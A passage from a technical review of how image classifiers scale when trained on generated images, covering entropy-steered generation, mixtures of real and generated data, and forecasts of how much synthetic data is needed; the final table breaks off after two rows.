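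*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) gives a more favourable result for a linear classifier with N weights, trained by minimising squared error. With training on all P available examples, the classification error falls as √(N/P), whereas with training on only the 2N hardest, it falls as N/P. Making the pool 100 times as large then cuts the error to a hundredth instead of a tenth. This requires correct labels, an accurate ranking of the examples by difficulty, and far more examples than weights. With far fewer examples than weights and a less accurate ranking, keeping every example is best.

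According to the theory in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, hard examples are best when the labels are reliable, and easy ones are best when they are not. In its ImageNet experiment, a network labelled photographs and chose which to keep. Keeping the easy ones worked better when that network had learned from 160,000 photographs, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. For generated images, the prompt may be a reliable label for "tench" but not for "crane", so whether to keep hard or easy images could depend on the class.

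### Deliberate Practice

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues avoid the wasted images by generating hard ones directly. Their method, Deliberate Practice, alternates between training and generation:

1. Generate a starting set at random and begin training the classifier on it.
2. At regular intervals, measure accuracy on real validation photographs.
3. If accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of checks, generate new images that leave the current classifier uncertain.
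4. Add them to the training set, keep all the old images and continue training.
5. Repeat from step 2. Near the end, stop adding images and lower the learning rate.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. Entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain, 0.69 when it divides its probability equally between two classes, and 6.91 when it divides it equally among 1,000. At every denoising step, the sampler adds a push towards higher entropy:

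guided direction = usual denoising direction + ω × ∇H(x̂₀)

Here x̂₀ is the sampler's current estimate of the finished image, and the gradient ∇H shows which small changes to the image would raise the entropy fastest. Setting ω to 0 gives ordinary sampling. The estimate is blurry but already contains colours and shapes, so the sampler can check how the classifier would respond without finishing the image each time. The prompt still pulls the image towards, say, a school bus, so the result should be a school bus that is hard to recognise. Early in training the method produced buses in odd colours, and later in training it produced buses with unusual shapes and viewpoints.

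This steering approximates pruning a large pool of images, which amounts to giving every possible image a weight π that is high for informative images. The generator can sample directly from the reweighted distribution if each step includes one extra term, the gradient of log π. Deliberate Practice treats log π as proportional to entropy.

The accompanying theorem covers a linear classifier with many input features. Each test example has a margin, which is positive if the classifier labels it correctly. The margins approximately follow a normal distribution, so

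error = Φ(−μ/σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Pruning helps when it raises μ/σ. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues calculate both from the fraction of examples kept, the number of features per example, the penalty on large weights and the angle between the ranking boundary and the true one. In their calculations, keeping the hardest examples gives the same accuracy with fewer training examples, until the pruning becomes too severe. The theorem assumes a fixed ranking, but a deep classifier's boundary moves during training, which is why the method recalculates the entropy for each new batch.

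### Results on 100 and 1,000 classes

The training sets contained only generated images. Real photographs were used only to decide when to generate more images and to measure accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs after 100,000 steps of training on images generated with class names as prompts. Each targeted set includes the random images that training started with.

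| Random images | Accuracy | Images in targeted set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 39.3% | 320,000 | 42.6% |
| 654,000 | 42.5% | 640,000 | 47.9% |
| 1.3 million | 44.1% | 1.3 million | 50.2% |
| 2.6 million | 45.0% | 2.0 million | 50.7% |
| 10 million | 45.6% | 7.8 million | 50.9% |
| 13 million | 45.6% | 13 million | 51.2% |

Half of the 1.3 million images in the targeted set were random. Adding 654,000 more random images to a random set the size of that half raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while adding 654,000 targeted images raised it by 7.7 points.

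A targeted image takes 1.82 times as long to generate as a random one. Half of the 640,000 images in the set that beat 13 million random images were also random, so the set took about as long to generate as 900,000 random images. That is about one-fourteenth of the time needed to generate 13 million, but the smaller set did not reduce training time.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training on 128,000 images from Deliberate Practice gave 62.7% accuracy, while 4 million random images gave 62.3%. The gain came from the steering. The same loop reached 61.6% with steering off (ω = 0) and 68.0% with ω = 0.05.

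The team also compared steering with pruning. Both methods started with 130,000 random images and added 130,000 harder ones after 17,000 steps. For pruning, the team chose the highest-entropy images from pools of up to 2.4 million. Steering matched pruning's accuracy with about a fifth of the computation and reached a higher peak accuracy. Since each steered image takes longer to generate, pruning must have needed about nine candidates for each image it kept.

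The random images were a weak baseline, however. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generated them at a guidance scale of 4. Fan and colleagues reached 47.8% with 1.3 million random Stable Diffusion images at a guidance scale of 2, also with class-name prompts and a ViT-B. That is higher than any of the random sets in the table, and using it as the baseline would reduce the advantage of targeting at that size from 6.1 points to 2.4. Much of the benefit may come from variety that a lower guidance scale would have provided without extra computation. The longer runs that reached 55.1% used a guidance scale of 3 and twice as many steps.

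The targeted curve also flattens. Increasing the set tenfold, from 1.3 to 13 million images, added only 1 point. The fixed number of training steps may partly explain this, since the model sees each image fewer times as the set grows. The same problem may have affected Fan and colleagues' run with 64 million images. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report that this run used 315,000 steps, hardly more than the 285,000 used for 4 million images.

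On ImageNet-100, Deliberate Practice reached 74.3% accuracy with 1.9 million images and 100,000 training steps, while Sarıyıldız and colleagues (2023) reached 73.3% with 6.5 million images and 635,000 steps. But the earlier classifier did better on ImageNet-V2, with 72.3% against 66.3% for Deliberate Practice.

Giving the generator more information may increase the classifier's maximum accuracy more than choosing among the generator's images does. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) gave a generator image features from DINOv2 or DINOv3, two pretrained vision models. On ImageNet-100, classifiers trained on its images outperformed one trained on real images once there were three times as many generated images as real ones. Accuracy peaked at 68.5% with a generator that received only class labels.

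### Uncertain images that are simply wrong

Entropy is high for an unusual school bus, but also for a malformed one or a picture of something else, so stronger steering produces more of all three. On ImageNet-100, raising ω from 0.05 to 0.07 lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 66.9%, and severe pruning did similar harm. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues think harmful outliers are the likely cause. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues had already warned in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) that strong steering can push an image out of its class, using the African chameleon as an example.

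Chan-Santiago and Shah add a check by a second classifier, trained on real photographs. They steer towards images with a high score on

score = loss of current classifier − 0.5 × loss of reference classifier

Suppose two images each have a loss of 3 under the current classifier. One that the reference classifier recognises easily, with a loss of 0.2, scores 2.9. A malformed one with a reference loss of 4 scores 1. When the team removed the reference term, the generator produced more images that the reference classifier got wrong.

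This check suits someone who has all of ImageNet and can train a good reference classifier. Its benefit at scale is unknown, because Chan-Santiago and Shah studied very small training sets. With 50 images per ImageNet class, their method reached 60.1% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for unsteered images from the same generator. Another recent method reached 60.2% without this score. All these classifiers also learned from the detailed outputs of a network trained on photographs, so these percentages can't be compared with those for Deliberate Practice.

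Targeting also makes a scaling curve harder to interpret. A curve for random images depends on the generator, prompt style and training recipe, and a targeted curve also depends on ω, the size of the starting set, the size of each addition and the rule for detecting a plateau. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues varied the starting set from 160,000 to 1.3 million images along their ImageNet-1k curve, so its points do not come from a single procedure. The small change in ω on ImageNet-100 lowered accuracy by about as much as the last tenfold increase in images raised it on ImageNet-1k.

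### Adding targeted images to photographs

The 2023 method steered generation only once, using a classifier already trained on photographs. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-LT, a subset of 115,800 photographs spread unevenly across classes, to which they added 1.3 million generated images. Half of each training batch was real. Steering by entropy gave 64.7% accuracy, steering by the classifier's loss gave 60.4%, and prompts alone gave 57.9%. A third signal, how far an image's features lay from its class average, gave 56.7%, which was worse than prompts alone, so the benefit of steering depended on the signal. In a separate comparison, entropy steering gave the highest accuracy but the worst FID and the lowest coverage of real images, so anyone selecting a method by standard quality scores would have rejected it.

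Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Active Generation for Image Classification*, come closest to testing targeted images with all of ImageNet. They set aside 10,000 training photographs and, after each epoch in the first half of training, checked which of these the classifier got wrong. Stable Diffusion 2.1 then generated variations on the misclassified photographs, keeping the object similar but changing the background. Two additional terms made each image less like earlier ones and harder to classify.

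| Network | Generated images | Photographs only | With random images | With targeted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 130,000 | 76.39% | 76.64% | 78.65% |
| ResNet-152 | 130,000 | 78.59% | 79.23% | 80.87% |
| ViT-S/16 | 80,000 | 79.89% | 80.23% | 81.12% |
| DeiT-B | 80,000 | 81.79% | 82.05% | 83.29% |

For all four networks, the gain was larger than Azizi and colleagues obtained with 1.2 million Imagen images. The photograph-only results match those of Azizi and colleagues exactly, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them. The random images are a fairer baseline, and the gains over them range from 0.9 to 2.0 points. Even this baseline may be weak, because the guidance scale was 15.

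Imitating misclassified photographs accounted for 1.3 points of the ResNet-50's 2.0-point advantage over random images, while making the images deliberately harder added only 0.3. Huang and colleagues did not test repeating the difficult photographs instead of imitating them, although *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* found that repeating slow-to-learn photographs provided much of the gain that generated images did.

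The extra compute was moderate. Training the ResNet-50 took 15.2 GPU-days, including 4.5 for generating images, compared with 9.6 on photographs alone. Generating ten times as many images would have taken about 40 GPU-days before any training. Huang and colleagues report results for only one number of generated images per ImageNet network, so it is unclear whether accuracy would keep rising with more targeted images or eventually fall, as it did with Imagen's images.

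## Scarce real data and unfamiliar test images

Adding generated images to the full ImageNet training set has raised accuracy by about 2.5 points at best. Classifiers trained on fewer photographs, or tested on pictures unlike their training photographs, can gain far more.

### From 100 photographs per class to 1,280

Yu et al. cut ImageNet to 100, 200 or 500 photographs per class and added 2.4 million generated images, using the same prompts and balanced batches as their main experiment. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

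| Photographs per class | ResNet-50, photographs only | With generated images | Gain | ResNet-152, photographs only | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.83 | 60.95 | +13.12 | 48.05 | 63.53 | +15.48 |
| 200 | 58.76 | 65.19 | +6.43 | 60.33 | 69.05 | +8.72 |
| 500 | 68.04 | 73.11 | +5.07 | 70.91 | 75.63 | +4.72 |
| All (about 1,280) | 76.74 | 78.93 | +2.19 | 79.28 | 81.05 | +1.77 |

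With 100 photographs per class, the generated images helped the ResNet-50 more than another 100 photographs per class did. With 500 photographs per class, the generated images still helped, but accuracy was 3.6 points lower than with the full set of photographs alone.

The averaging model predicts this pattern because the variance V is almost 13 times as large with 100 photographs per class as with 1,280. If V = 1 and B = 1.3 for full ImageNet, B is a tenth of V for the smallest set, and pooling more generated images never raises the error.

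Training length probably inflates the largest gains. Yu et al. trained all the low-data classifiers for 100 epochs. If an epoch covered the whole training set, the classifier for the smallest mixture trained on each photograph about 1,250 times, compared with 100 times for the baseline, and had about six times as many weight updates. The baselines also used a smaller batch size and learning rate, because large batches gave much worse results with so few photographs.

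A second experiment compares classes within one classifier, a ResNet-50, so all of them share the same training schedule. Yu et al. kept 1,300 photographs of the most common class and progressively fewer of the others, down to six or seven for the rarest. Adding 2.4 million generated images raised accuracy by 2.6 points on classes with more than 800 photographs, 3.2 points on those with 300 to 800, and 6.4 points on those with fewer than 300. But the rare classes had far more errors to begin with, and the generated images removed about 10% of them, compared with about 12% of the errors in the common classes. The generated images presumably also made the training set more balanced, which helps rare classes regardless of what the images look like.

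### Two images for each caption

CLIP learns to give each image and its caption similar features, so it can classify an image without further training by finding the class name whose features are closest to the image's. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP models on between 1 million and 371 million captions from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. They used Stable Diffusion to generate a second image for each caption.

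The mixture therefore has two images per caption, one real and one generated. Each time a caption came up in training, the software picked one of its two images at random. Every model trained for 32 passes through its captions, so those trained on the mixture used each image about 16 times and trained no longer than the others. The table gives average percent accuracy over 15 classification datasets.

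| Captions | Generated only | Real only | Both | Gain over real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 | +6.6 |
| 2 million | 12.9 | 17.6 | 25.7 | +8.1 |
| 4 million | 21.0 | 31.4 | 36.9 | +5.5 |
| 8 million | 27.4 | 41.5 | 45.6 | +4.1 |
| 16 million | 33.9 | 49.8 | 51.9 | +2.1 |
| 128 million | 42.9 | 62.3 | 63.4 | +1.1 |
| 371 million | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 | +0.4 |

With 1 million captions, the generated images raised accuracy on all 15 datasets, but with 371 million they lowered it on nine. Average accuracy still rose slightly with 371 million, but it would have fallen slightly without EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which accuracy jumped up and down from one training size to the next.

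In the same table, 1 million real images plus 1 million generated ones gave 16.5%, close to the 17.6% from 2 million real images. Adding generated images therefore brought 86% of the gain from doubling the real data. That fraction fell to 59% at 2 million captions, 54% at 4 million and 49% at 8 million. Doubling the real data also doubled the number of captions and the amount of training, so these fractions probably understate the value of a generated image relative to a real one. The extra captions and training do not explain as easily why the fraction fell as the dataset grew.

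### How many generated images replace a photograph

Wang and colleagues measured the same decline on ImageNet-100. They started with 65, 260 or 1,300 photographs per class and doubled the training set with either more photographs, images from Stable Diffusion 3, or images from a diffusion transformer trained only on the starting photographs. The classifier was a ResNet-50.

| Photographs per class | Photographs only | Doubled with photographs | Doubled with Stable Diffusion 3 | Doubled with own generator |
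|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 26.07% | +17.14 | +15.24 | +8.29 |
| 260 | 62.78% | +12.74 | +9.53 | +4.18 |
| 1,300 | 85.41% | – | +1.50 | +0.71 |

All the classifiers in the last two rows trained for 120,000 steps, so the smaller gains with 1,300 photographs per class don't come from a difference in training length. (In the first row, the baseline had only half as many steps as the mixtures.)

The pattern didn't hold for a vision transformer, which learned poorly from so few images. Adding Stable Diffusion 3 images improved it by 3.1, 4.6 and 3.4 points at the three sizes. A classifier can evidently have too little data to benefit much from one generated image per photograph.

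To turn such results into an exchange rate, Wang and colleagues fitted accuracy to the numbers of real and generated images, separately for each starting size:

accuracy = b₁ log(real) + b₂ log(generated) + b₃ log(real + generated) + b₄

From this they drew equal-accuracy curves, which work like contour lines on a map. Each curve joins the combinations of extra photographs and generated images that should give the same accuracy. They then summarised the curves for each dataset and type of generator in one equation:

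g/n = c₁^(10n/N) × (c₂^(r/n) − 1)

Here n is the number of photographs at the start, N is the size of the full dataset, r is the number of extra photographs, and g is the number of generated images that would have the same effect as those extra photographs. The constants c₁ and c₂ are fitted. If c₂ is above 1, each additional photograph takes more generated images to replace than the one before.

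For CIFAR-10, with a generator trained only on the starting photographs, c₁ is 0.88 and c₂ is 2.53. Suppose someone has 5,000 photographs and wants the benefit of 5,000 more. Then n = r = 5,000 and N = 50,000, so

g = 5,000 × 0.88 × (2.53 − 1) ≈ 6,700

By the same equation, 10,000 extra photographs correspond to about 23,800 generated images, so matching the second 5,000 photographs takes two and a half times as many generated images as matching the first.

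The measured accuracies show that it takes nearly 10,000 generated images, not 6,700, to match 5,000 added photographs. Adding the photographs raised accuracy from 74.20% to 83.56%, while adding 5,000 generated images gave 81.51% and adding 10,000 gave 83.66%. Even 25,000 generated images were too few to match 10,000 added photographs.

On BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of eight types of blood cell, the equation is wrong about which kind of image helps more. It implies that, with 6,000 real images to start from, adding about 3,300 generated images helps as much as adding 6,000 real ones. In the measurements, adding 6,000 generated images gave 97.62%, while adding 6,000 real ones gave 97.83%. Generated images did better only when 12,000 were added, which gave 97.95%.

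These errors probably arise because the final equation was fitted to the output of the first fit, not to the measurements. It also has to cover several starting sizes with two constants, and for ImageNet-100 and BloodMNIST it is based on only two sizes each. Wang and colleagues offer it as high-level guidance, but reading the tables directly is safer, even for the datasets they tested.

### Where the information comes from

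On ImageNet-100, the number of generated images needed to match a real photograph depended heavily on the kind of generator. With 260 photographs per class, adding 130,000 images from the generator trained on those photographs raised accuracy to 70.07%, slightly less than the 70.73% reached by adding 13,000 more photographs. Adding 130,000 Stable Diffusion 3 images instead raised it to 78.17%. Stable Diffusion 3 had been trained on a huge outside collection, so its images could contain information missing from the 260 photographs per class.

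On CIFAR-10, a generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier did better than an outside generator, an older version of Stable Diffusion, except when there were only 50 photographs per class. With all 50,000 photographs, adding one generated image per photograph gained 1.93 points with the generator trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 with Stable Diffusion. CIFAR-10 pictures are small and simple, so a generator can learn them well from a few thousand examples and produce images that match the test photographs more closely.

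A generator trained on the classifier's own photographs can't add information to them, because processing data can't increase the information they contain about the world (the data processing inequality). But a classifier doesn't extract everything its training set contains. A mirrored photograph of a frog holds no new information, yet mirroring helps a classifier learn that left and right don't matter. Without such alterations, Wang and colleagues got 85.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random mirroring raised it to 89.04%, random cropping to 89.90%, and one generated image per photograph to 90.53%. Adding the generated images also doubled the number of training steps, which may explain their lead over cropping.

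When a generator has been trained on outside data, a more direct alternative is to find the relevant photographs in that data and train the classifier on them. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of 2 billion captioned images. For five classification tasks, the team generated images with Stable Diffusion and retrieved photographs from LAION-2B whose captions or content matched the class names. They kept the best-matching 30% of each set to fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model.

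Fine-tuning on generated images worked no better than fine-tuning on retrieved ones on any task. The difference was clearest in identifying aircraft models, measured by linear probing, in which a simple final layer learns the task from the network's features. Accuracy was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved photographs. Matching the results from 15,000 retrieved photographs took 500,000 generated images. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the results worse.

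Generated images of the Airbus A320, which has one engine on each wing, often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. To separate such mistakes from flaws in fine detail, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This introduces the generator's typical flaws but keeps the content roughly right. Even a little added noise lowered accuracy on aircraft, while on ImageNet it took a fairly large amount to do much harm. Photographs altered that much were still better training data than fully generated images, so wrong content also explains some of the gap.

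These results don't carry over fully to an ImageNet classifier trained from scratch. The CLIP model had already been trained on LAION-2B, which includes the photographs used to train Stable Diffusion, so it had less to gain from the generated images. Geng and colleagues also cite earlier work by Max Burg and others, in which retrieved photographs beat generated images when real data was scarce, but the two did equally well when added to full ImageNet. In both settings, an outside generator still passes on part of the information in its training photographs, with errors, so those photographs are worth trying first if they are available. When they are private or proprietary, the generator may be the only way to use them.

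The quality of the generator matters most when photographs are scarce. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers for ten animal classes on 13,000 generated images, either from Stable Diffusion 2 with plain prompts or from Stable Diffusion 3 with varied captions. Without photographs, classifiers trained on the Stable Diffusion 3 images were 12 points more accurate. The difference shrank to 8.7 points with 13 photographs per class and 1.3 points with 130, and it disappeared with 1,300.

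### When the photographs are the wrong ones

In all these comparisons, a real image helped at least as much as a generated one, because the real training images resembled the test images. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the real training images look different from the test images. A museum visitor photographs a painting, and software has to find that painting in the museum's catalogue. Catalogue photographs are frontal and evenly lit, while visitors take theirs at an angle, under gallery lighting and sometimes through glass.

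The team placed catalogue images of 4,898 paintings on the wall of a computer-modelled gallery, with random frames and lighting, and rendered each painting from five angles. They then trained a network on 12,403 images, replacing catalogue photographs with rendered views in steps of 20%. The score is average precision, which rewards correct matches made with high confidence.

| Share of rendered views | Average precision | Paintings identified |
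|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.18 | 70.27% |
| 20% | 71.10 | 73.65% |
| 60% | 72.27 | 73.65% |
| 100% | 73.47 | 75.00% |

In this experiment, generated images outperformed the real ones they replaced. The test used only 148 visitor photographs, so the difference between the first and last rows is seven paintings, but generated images also helped in a larger test of 1,003 visitor photographs mixed with thousands of unrelated pictures. There, adding 24,490 rendered views to the museum's full training set of 397,121 catalogue photographs raised average precision from 35.97 to 38.48.

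The viewing angles seem to explain most of the gain. Training on frontal views alone scored 68.55, hardly better than training on catalogue photographs, although the frontal set was also much smaller. Adding blur, noise and compression to imitate a phone camera lowered the score by up to 3.8 points. Bartkowiak and colleagues found that a general vision model placed the rendered views no closer to visitors' photographs than it placed the catalogue photographs.

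Unlike Stable Diffusion's images, the rendered views came from graphics software, which copies the painting exactly and calculates how it looks from the side. This adds accurate information about geometry that no catalogue photograph contains. A text-to-image model asked for the same painting at an angle might well change it. The study shows that real images are not always better training data, but it gives little reason to expect images from off-the-shelf generators to outperform real ones in a similar test.

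### Drawings, paintings and other renditions

ImageNet classifiers face a similar mismatch when they classify images that aren't photographs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Fan and colleagues tested their ViT-B classifiers on both, and also on ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent. Except for the photographs in the first two rows, all the training images came from Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2.

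| Training images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million photographs | 40.3 | 29.4 | 15.6 |
| 1.3 million photographs | 42.2 | 31.2 | 18.7 |
| 1 million, 80 templates | 52.9 | 33.5 | 5.1 |
| 64 million, 80 templates | 69.3 | 44.7 | 11.5 |
| 1 million, captions | 35.7 | 19.5 | 7.2 |
| 64 million, captions | 53.2 | 32.2 | 16.0 |
| 64 million, class names | 52.5 | 32.4 | 9.4 |

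A classifier trained on 64 million images generated from template prompts scored 27 points higher on ImageNet-R than one trained on all of ImageNet, but 19 points lower on the photographs of ImageNet-V2. The advantage on ImageNet-R doesn't depend on having more images, since the classifier trained on generated images also scored higher when both training sets had a million.

A million images generated from captions, by contrast, gave lower accuracy than a million photographs on both sets of renditions. It took many more generated images and longer training to overtake the photographs on ImageNet-R.

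The wording of the prompts accounts for the difference. The captions describe photographs, while the 80 templates, which CLIP's developers wrote, include phrases such as "a sculpture of a", "a cartoon" and "a sketch of a". The training set made with the templates therefore contained sculptures, cartoons and sketches of every class, so ImageNet-R was no longer very unfamiliar to the classifier trained on it. The results on ImageNet-A support this reading. Its difficult images are photographs, and the classifiers trained on generated images did worse on them than those trained on all of ImageNet, whatever the prompts.

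Training on a mixture of real and generated images can help on both kinds of test. Yu et al.'s generated images added 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points on the ImageNet validation set and more on drawings and other renditions. The table gives these gains for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +7.55 | +5.77 |
| ResNet-101 | +5.40 | +4.14 |
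| ResNet-152 | +3.64 | +4.16 |
| DeiT-S | +13.80 | +11.75 |
| DeiT-B | +11.34 | +9.67 |
| DeiT-L | +10.11 | +9.47 |

Half of these images imitated art styles such as sketches, charcoal drawings, cartoons and origami. Yu et al. measured how much the styles contributed by comparing them with realistic scenes, using 2.4 million generated images.

| Generated images added | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
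|---|---|---|
| None | 25.01% | 24.55% |
| Realistic scenes | 27.71% | 26.91% |
| Art styles | 30.41% | 29.67% |
| Half of each | 30.32% | 29.45% |

Realistic scenes alone provided about half the gain, so variety in backgrounds and poses helps even when the test images are drawings. Art styles roughly doubled that gain, and 1.2 million styled images worked almost as well as 2.4 million.

The transformers gained two to three times as much as most of the ResNets. This may be because the ResNets use separate batch normalisation for real and generated images, and apply the values learned from photographs even to drawings, which look more like the styled generated images. Running the ResNets on ImageNet-Sketch with the values learned from generated images would be an easy way to test this.

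None of these experiments compared generated drawings with real ones. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that drawings retrieved from the web would work at least as well, so the gains on ImageNet-Sketch are better evidence for including drawings in the training set than for generating them.

Training on generated images also works almost as well as training on photographs when the network has to learn new classes. Fan and colleagues froze their ImageNet classifiers and trained a new final layer on real photographs from each of 15 other datasets. Average accuracy was 77.2% for the network trained on ImageNet photographs and 75.5% for the one trained on 64 million template images. Most of the second network's shortfall on ImageNet was evidently specific to ImageNet's classes and photographs, and a final layer trained on real examples could make up for much of it.

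## Predicting the curve and setting a data budget

Someone who has trained a few classifiers with small synthetic budgets may want to predict accuracy at a larger budget and decide when to stop adding images. This requires a formula with few enough parameters to fit from a handful of runs, and the fitted curve must keep the right shape at larger budgets.

Three shapes cover most of the curves measured on ImageNet. The third is the pooled-error formula from the averaging model.

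| Shape | Formula | Unknowns | Effect of adding images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | error = A/Dᵏ | A, k | Always helps |
| Power law with a floor | error = E + A/Dᵏ | E, A, k | Helps less and less |
| Pooled mixture | error = s²B + V(1 − s) | B, V | Can help, then hurt |

The choice of shape therefore decides much of the forecast before any fitting.

### Estimators built for photographs

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), Lucas, Acuna and colleagues tested how well small runs predict the number of photographs needed to reach a target accuracy. They trained ResNets on growing subsets of ImageNet, fitted four kinds of curve to the results from the smallest subsets, and compared the predictions with the results from larger subsets. Their power law includes a constant, so it is the version with a floor. The table gives the typical prediction error in percentage points of accuracy.

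| Curve | Fitted to 10% of ImageNet | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 23.9 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Logarithm | 17.2 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Algebraic root | 60.1 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Arctangent | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

A curve that predicts accuracy well can still give a poor estimate of how much data is needed. The arctangent curve had the smallest error in predicted accuracy at every dataset size, but when it was fitted to 10% of ImageNet, its estimate for reaching 67% accuracy was about 4.5 million photographs. The actual number was about 900,000. Even when fitted to 600,000 photographs, the four curves gave estimates that were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

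A small error in predicted accuracy can cause a large error in the estimated number of images needed, because accuracy rises slowly at the dataset sizes where these decisions are made. If doubling the data adds x points of accuracy, a forecast error of e points changes the estimate by a factor of 2^(e/x). In Fan and colleagues' experiment, going from 8 to 16 million Stable Diffusion images added 0.6 points, so a one-point error there would change the estimate about threefold.

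Lucas and colleagues recommend buying data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each. In simulations on ImageNet that started from 10% of the data, collecting the amount the power law predicted yielded, at worst, 43% of the photographs needed in one round and 85% over five. When they aimed slightly above the real target, by a margin tuned on CIFAR-10, five rounds with the power law always yielded enough. If only one round is possible, they suggest fitting several curves and treating the highest and lowest estimates as a range. In image classification, this range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time.

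No single curve is reliably best. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) reports the lowest average error for a piecewise power law, followed on classification tasks by the ordinary power law and the arctangent.

These estimators are of limited use for generated images because they were designed to predict the effect of adding more data of the same kind. Lucas and colleagues considered only curves that keep rising. *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources* (Hashimoto, 2021) comes closer to the problem, with a formula for training sets drawn from several sources of different cost and quality. The formula is a simple ratio of polynomials that can be fitted with a few training runs. Its predictions explained about 90% of the variation in performance on two standard tasks and 83% on translation and question answering. That is accurate enough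 to rank mixtures well, but it may not be precise enough to detect a gain of one point on ImageNet.

### A law for weighted mixtures

Jain and colleagues extend their weighted average of two sources to a general law for the test error of a mixture. It works with excess error, the error above the lowest that unlimited real data could reach:

excess error = α²F + [α²(G − F)^(1/β) + (1 − α)²P^(1/β)]^β

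α is the total weight on the generated data. P is the excess error from training on the n photographs alone, and G is the excess error from training on the m generated images alone. F is the value G would approach with unlimited generated images, and β is the exponent for how fast error falls as photographs are added. With β = 1, the law becomes the weighted-error formula for averages. Ordinary pooling corresponds to α = s, so the law can also describe a curve that turns down.

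All its inputs come from classifiers trained on one source at a time:

1. Train on several numbers of photographs and fit error = R + a/n^β. This gives β and the lowest reachable error, R.
2. Train on several numbers of generated images, test on photographs and fit a second curve of the same form. Its floor minus R is F.
3. Take the errors of the two single-source classifiers at the chosen n and m, and subtract R to get P and G. For a synthetic budget that nobody has generated yet, read G off the second curve.
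4. Calculate the law for a range of weights and keep the weight with the lowest predicted error.
5. Repeat for other values of m to find the smallest budget that reaches the target.

Suppose photographs alone give an excess error of 10% and generated images alone give 25%, with F = 19.9% and β = 0.404. The law then predicts 9.2% at the best weight, about 0.2, but 11.1% at a weight of 0.5, the weight that results from pooling equal numbers of each. Unlimited generated images would lower the 9.2% by less than 0.1 points, so in this example choosing the weight matters far more than enlarging the budget.

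Jain and colleagues note two weaknesses in the law. It uses one exponent for both data sources, although their fits often gave a different exponent for each, in which case they used the one from real data. It also assumes that enough real data would reduce the error to the lowest that any method could achieve, which isn't possible for a network of limited size. They suggest adding a term for network size.

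### The test on CIFAR

The values of F and β in that example come from Jain and colleagues' only test on image classification. Their real data were the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, and their second source was CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 photographs of other things. A network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs gave each CIFAR-100 photograph one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. The researchers then trained nine-layer ResNets on mixtures of different sizes and weights, averaged ten runs for each, and found that the law predicted the test error well.

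The experiment included neither generated images nor ImageNet, and a law that works for CIFAR-100's photographs may not work for generated images, which have different flaws. CIFAR-100's photographs show the wrong objects but have real texture and variety, whereas Stable Diffusion's images of a tench usually show a fish but have slightly wrong texture and too little variety.

For each pair of n and m, Jain and colleagues measured the two single-source errors and used the law to predict the errors at weights in between. This is a demanding test of how error depends on α, since most scaling laws ignore settings like α. But they did not use the law to predict the error for an m larger than any already measured, which a buyer of images would need to set a budget.

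The labels are another reason for doubt, because the network that produced them had been trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. In mixtures with fewer real photographs than that, the second source therefore carried information from photographs outside the mixture. The fit also gave a minimum reachable error of 0.13%, far lower than such a small network would be likely to reach. The law could still interpolate well with that value, but long extrapolations would be suspect.

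### A forecast for the Imagen mixtures

Azizi and colleagues' ten measurements are enough to test the simpler pooled-error formula, using the change in accuracy as a rough stand-in for the change in error. Testing the full law requires single-source curves, which they did not publish.

The interpolated break-even share is about 0.77 for the 256-pixel images and 0.80 for the 1024-pixel ones. The formula predicts that accuracy peaks at half the break-even share, or about 0.38 and 0.40. Those shares correspond to about 750,000 and 790,000 generated images, fewer than the 1.2 million in the smallest mixture measured. The predicted peaks are only about 0.1 points higher than the accuracy of that mixture, so generating fewer images would have hardly changed the result.

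The table gives the change in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, relative to training on photographs alone. The gain at one generated image per photograph is measured, and the rest of the curve comes from the formula, scaled to match that gain.

| Generated per photograph | 256 pixels, formula | Measured | 1024 pixels, formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (used to set the scale) | +1.22 | +1.22 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
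| 2 | +0.61 | +0.77 | +1.00 | +1.09 |
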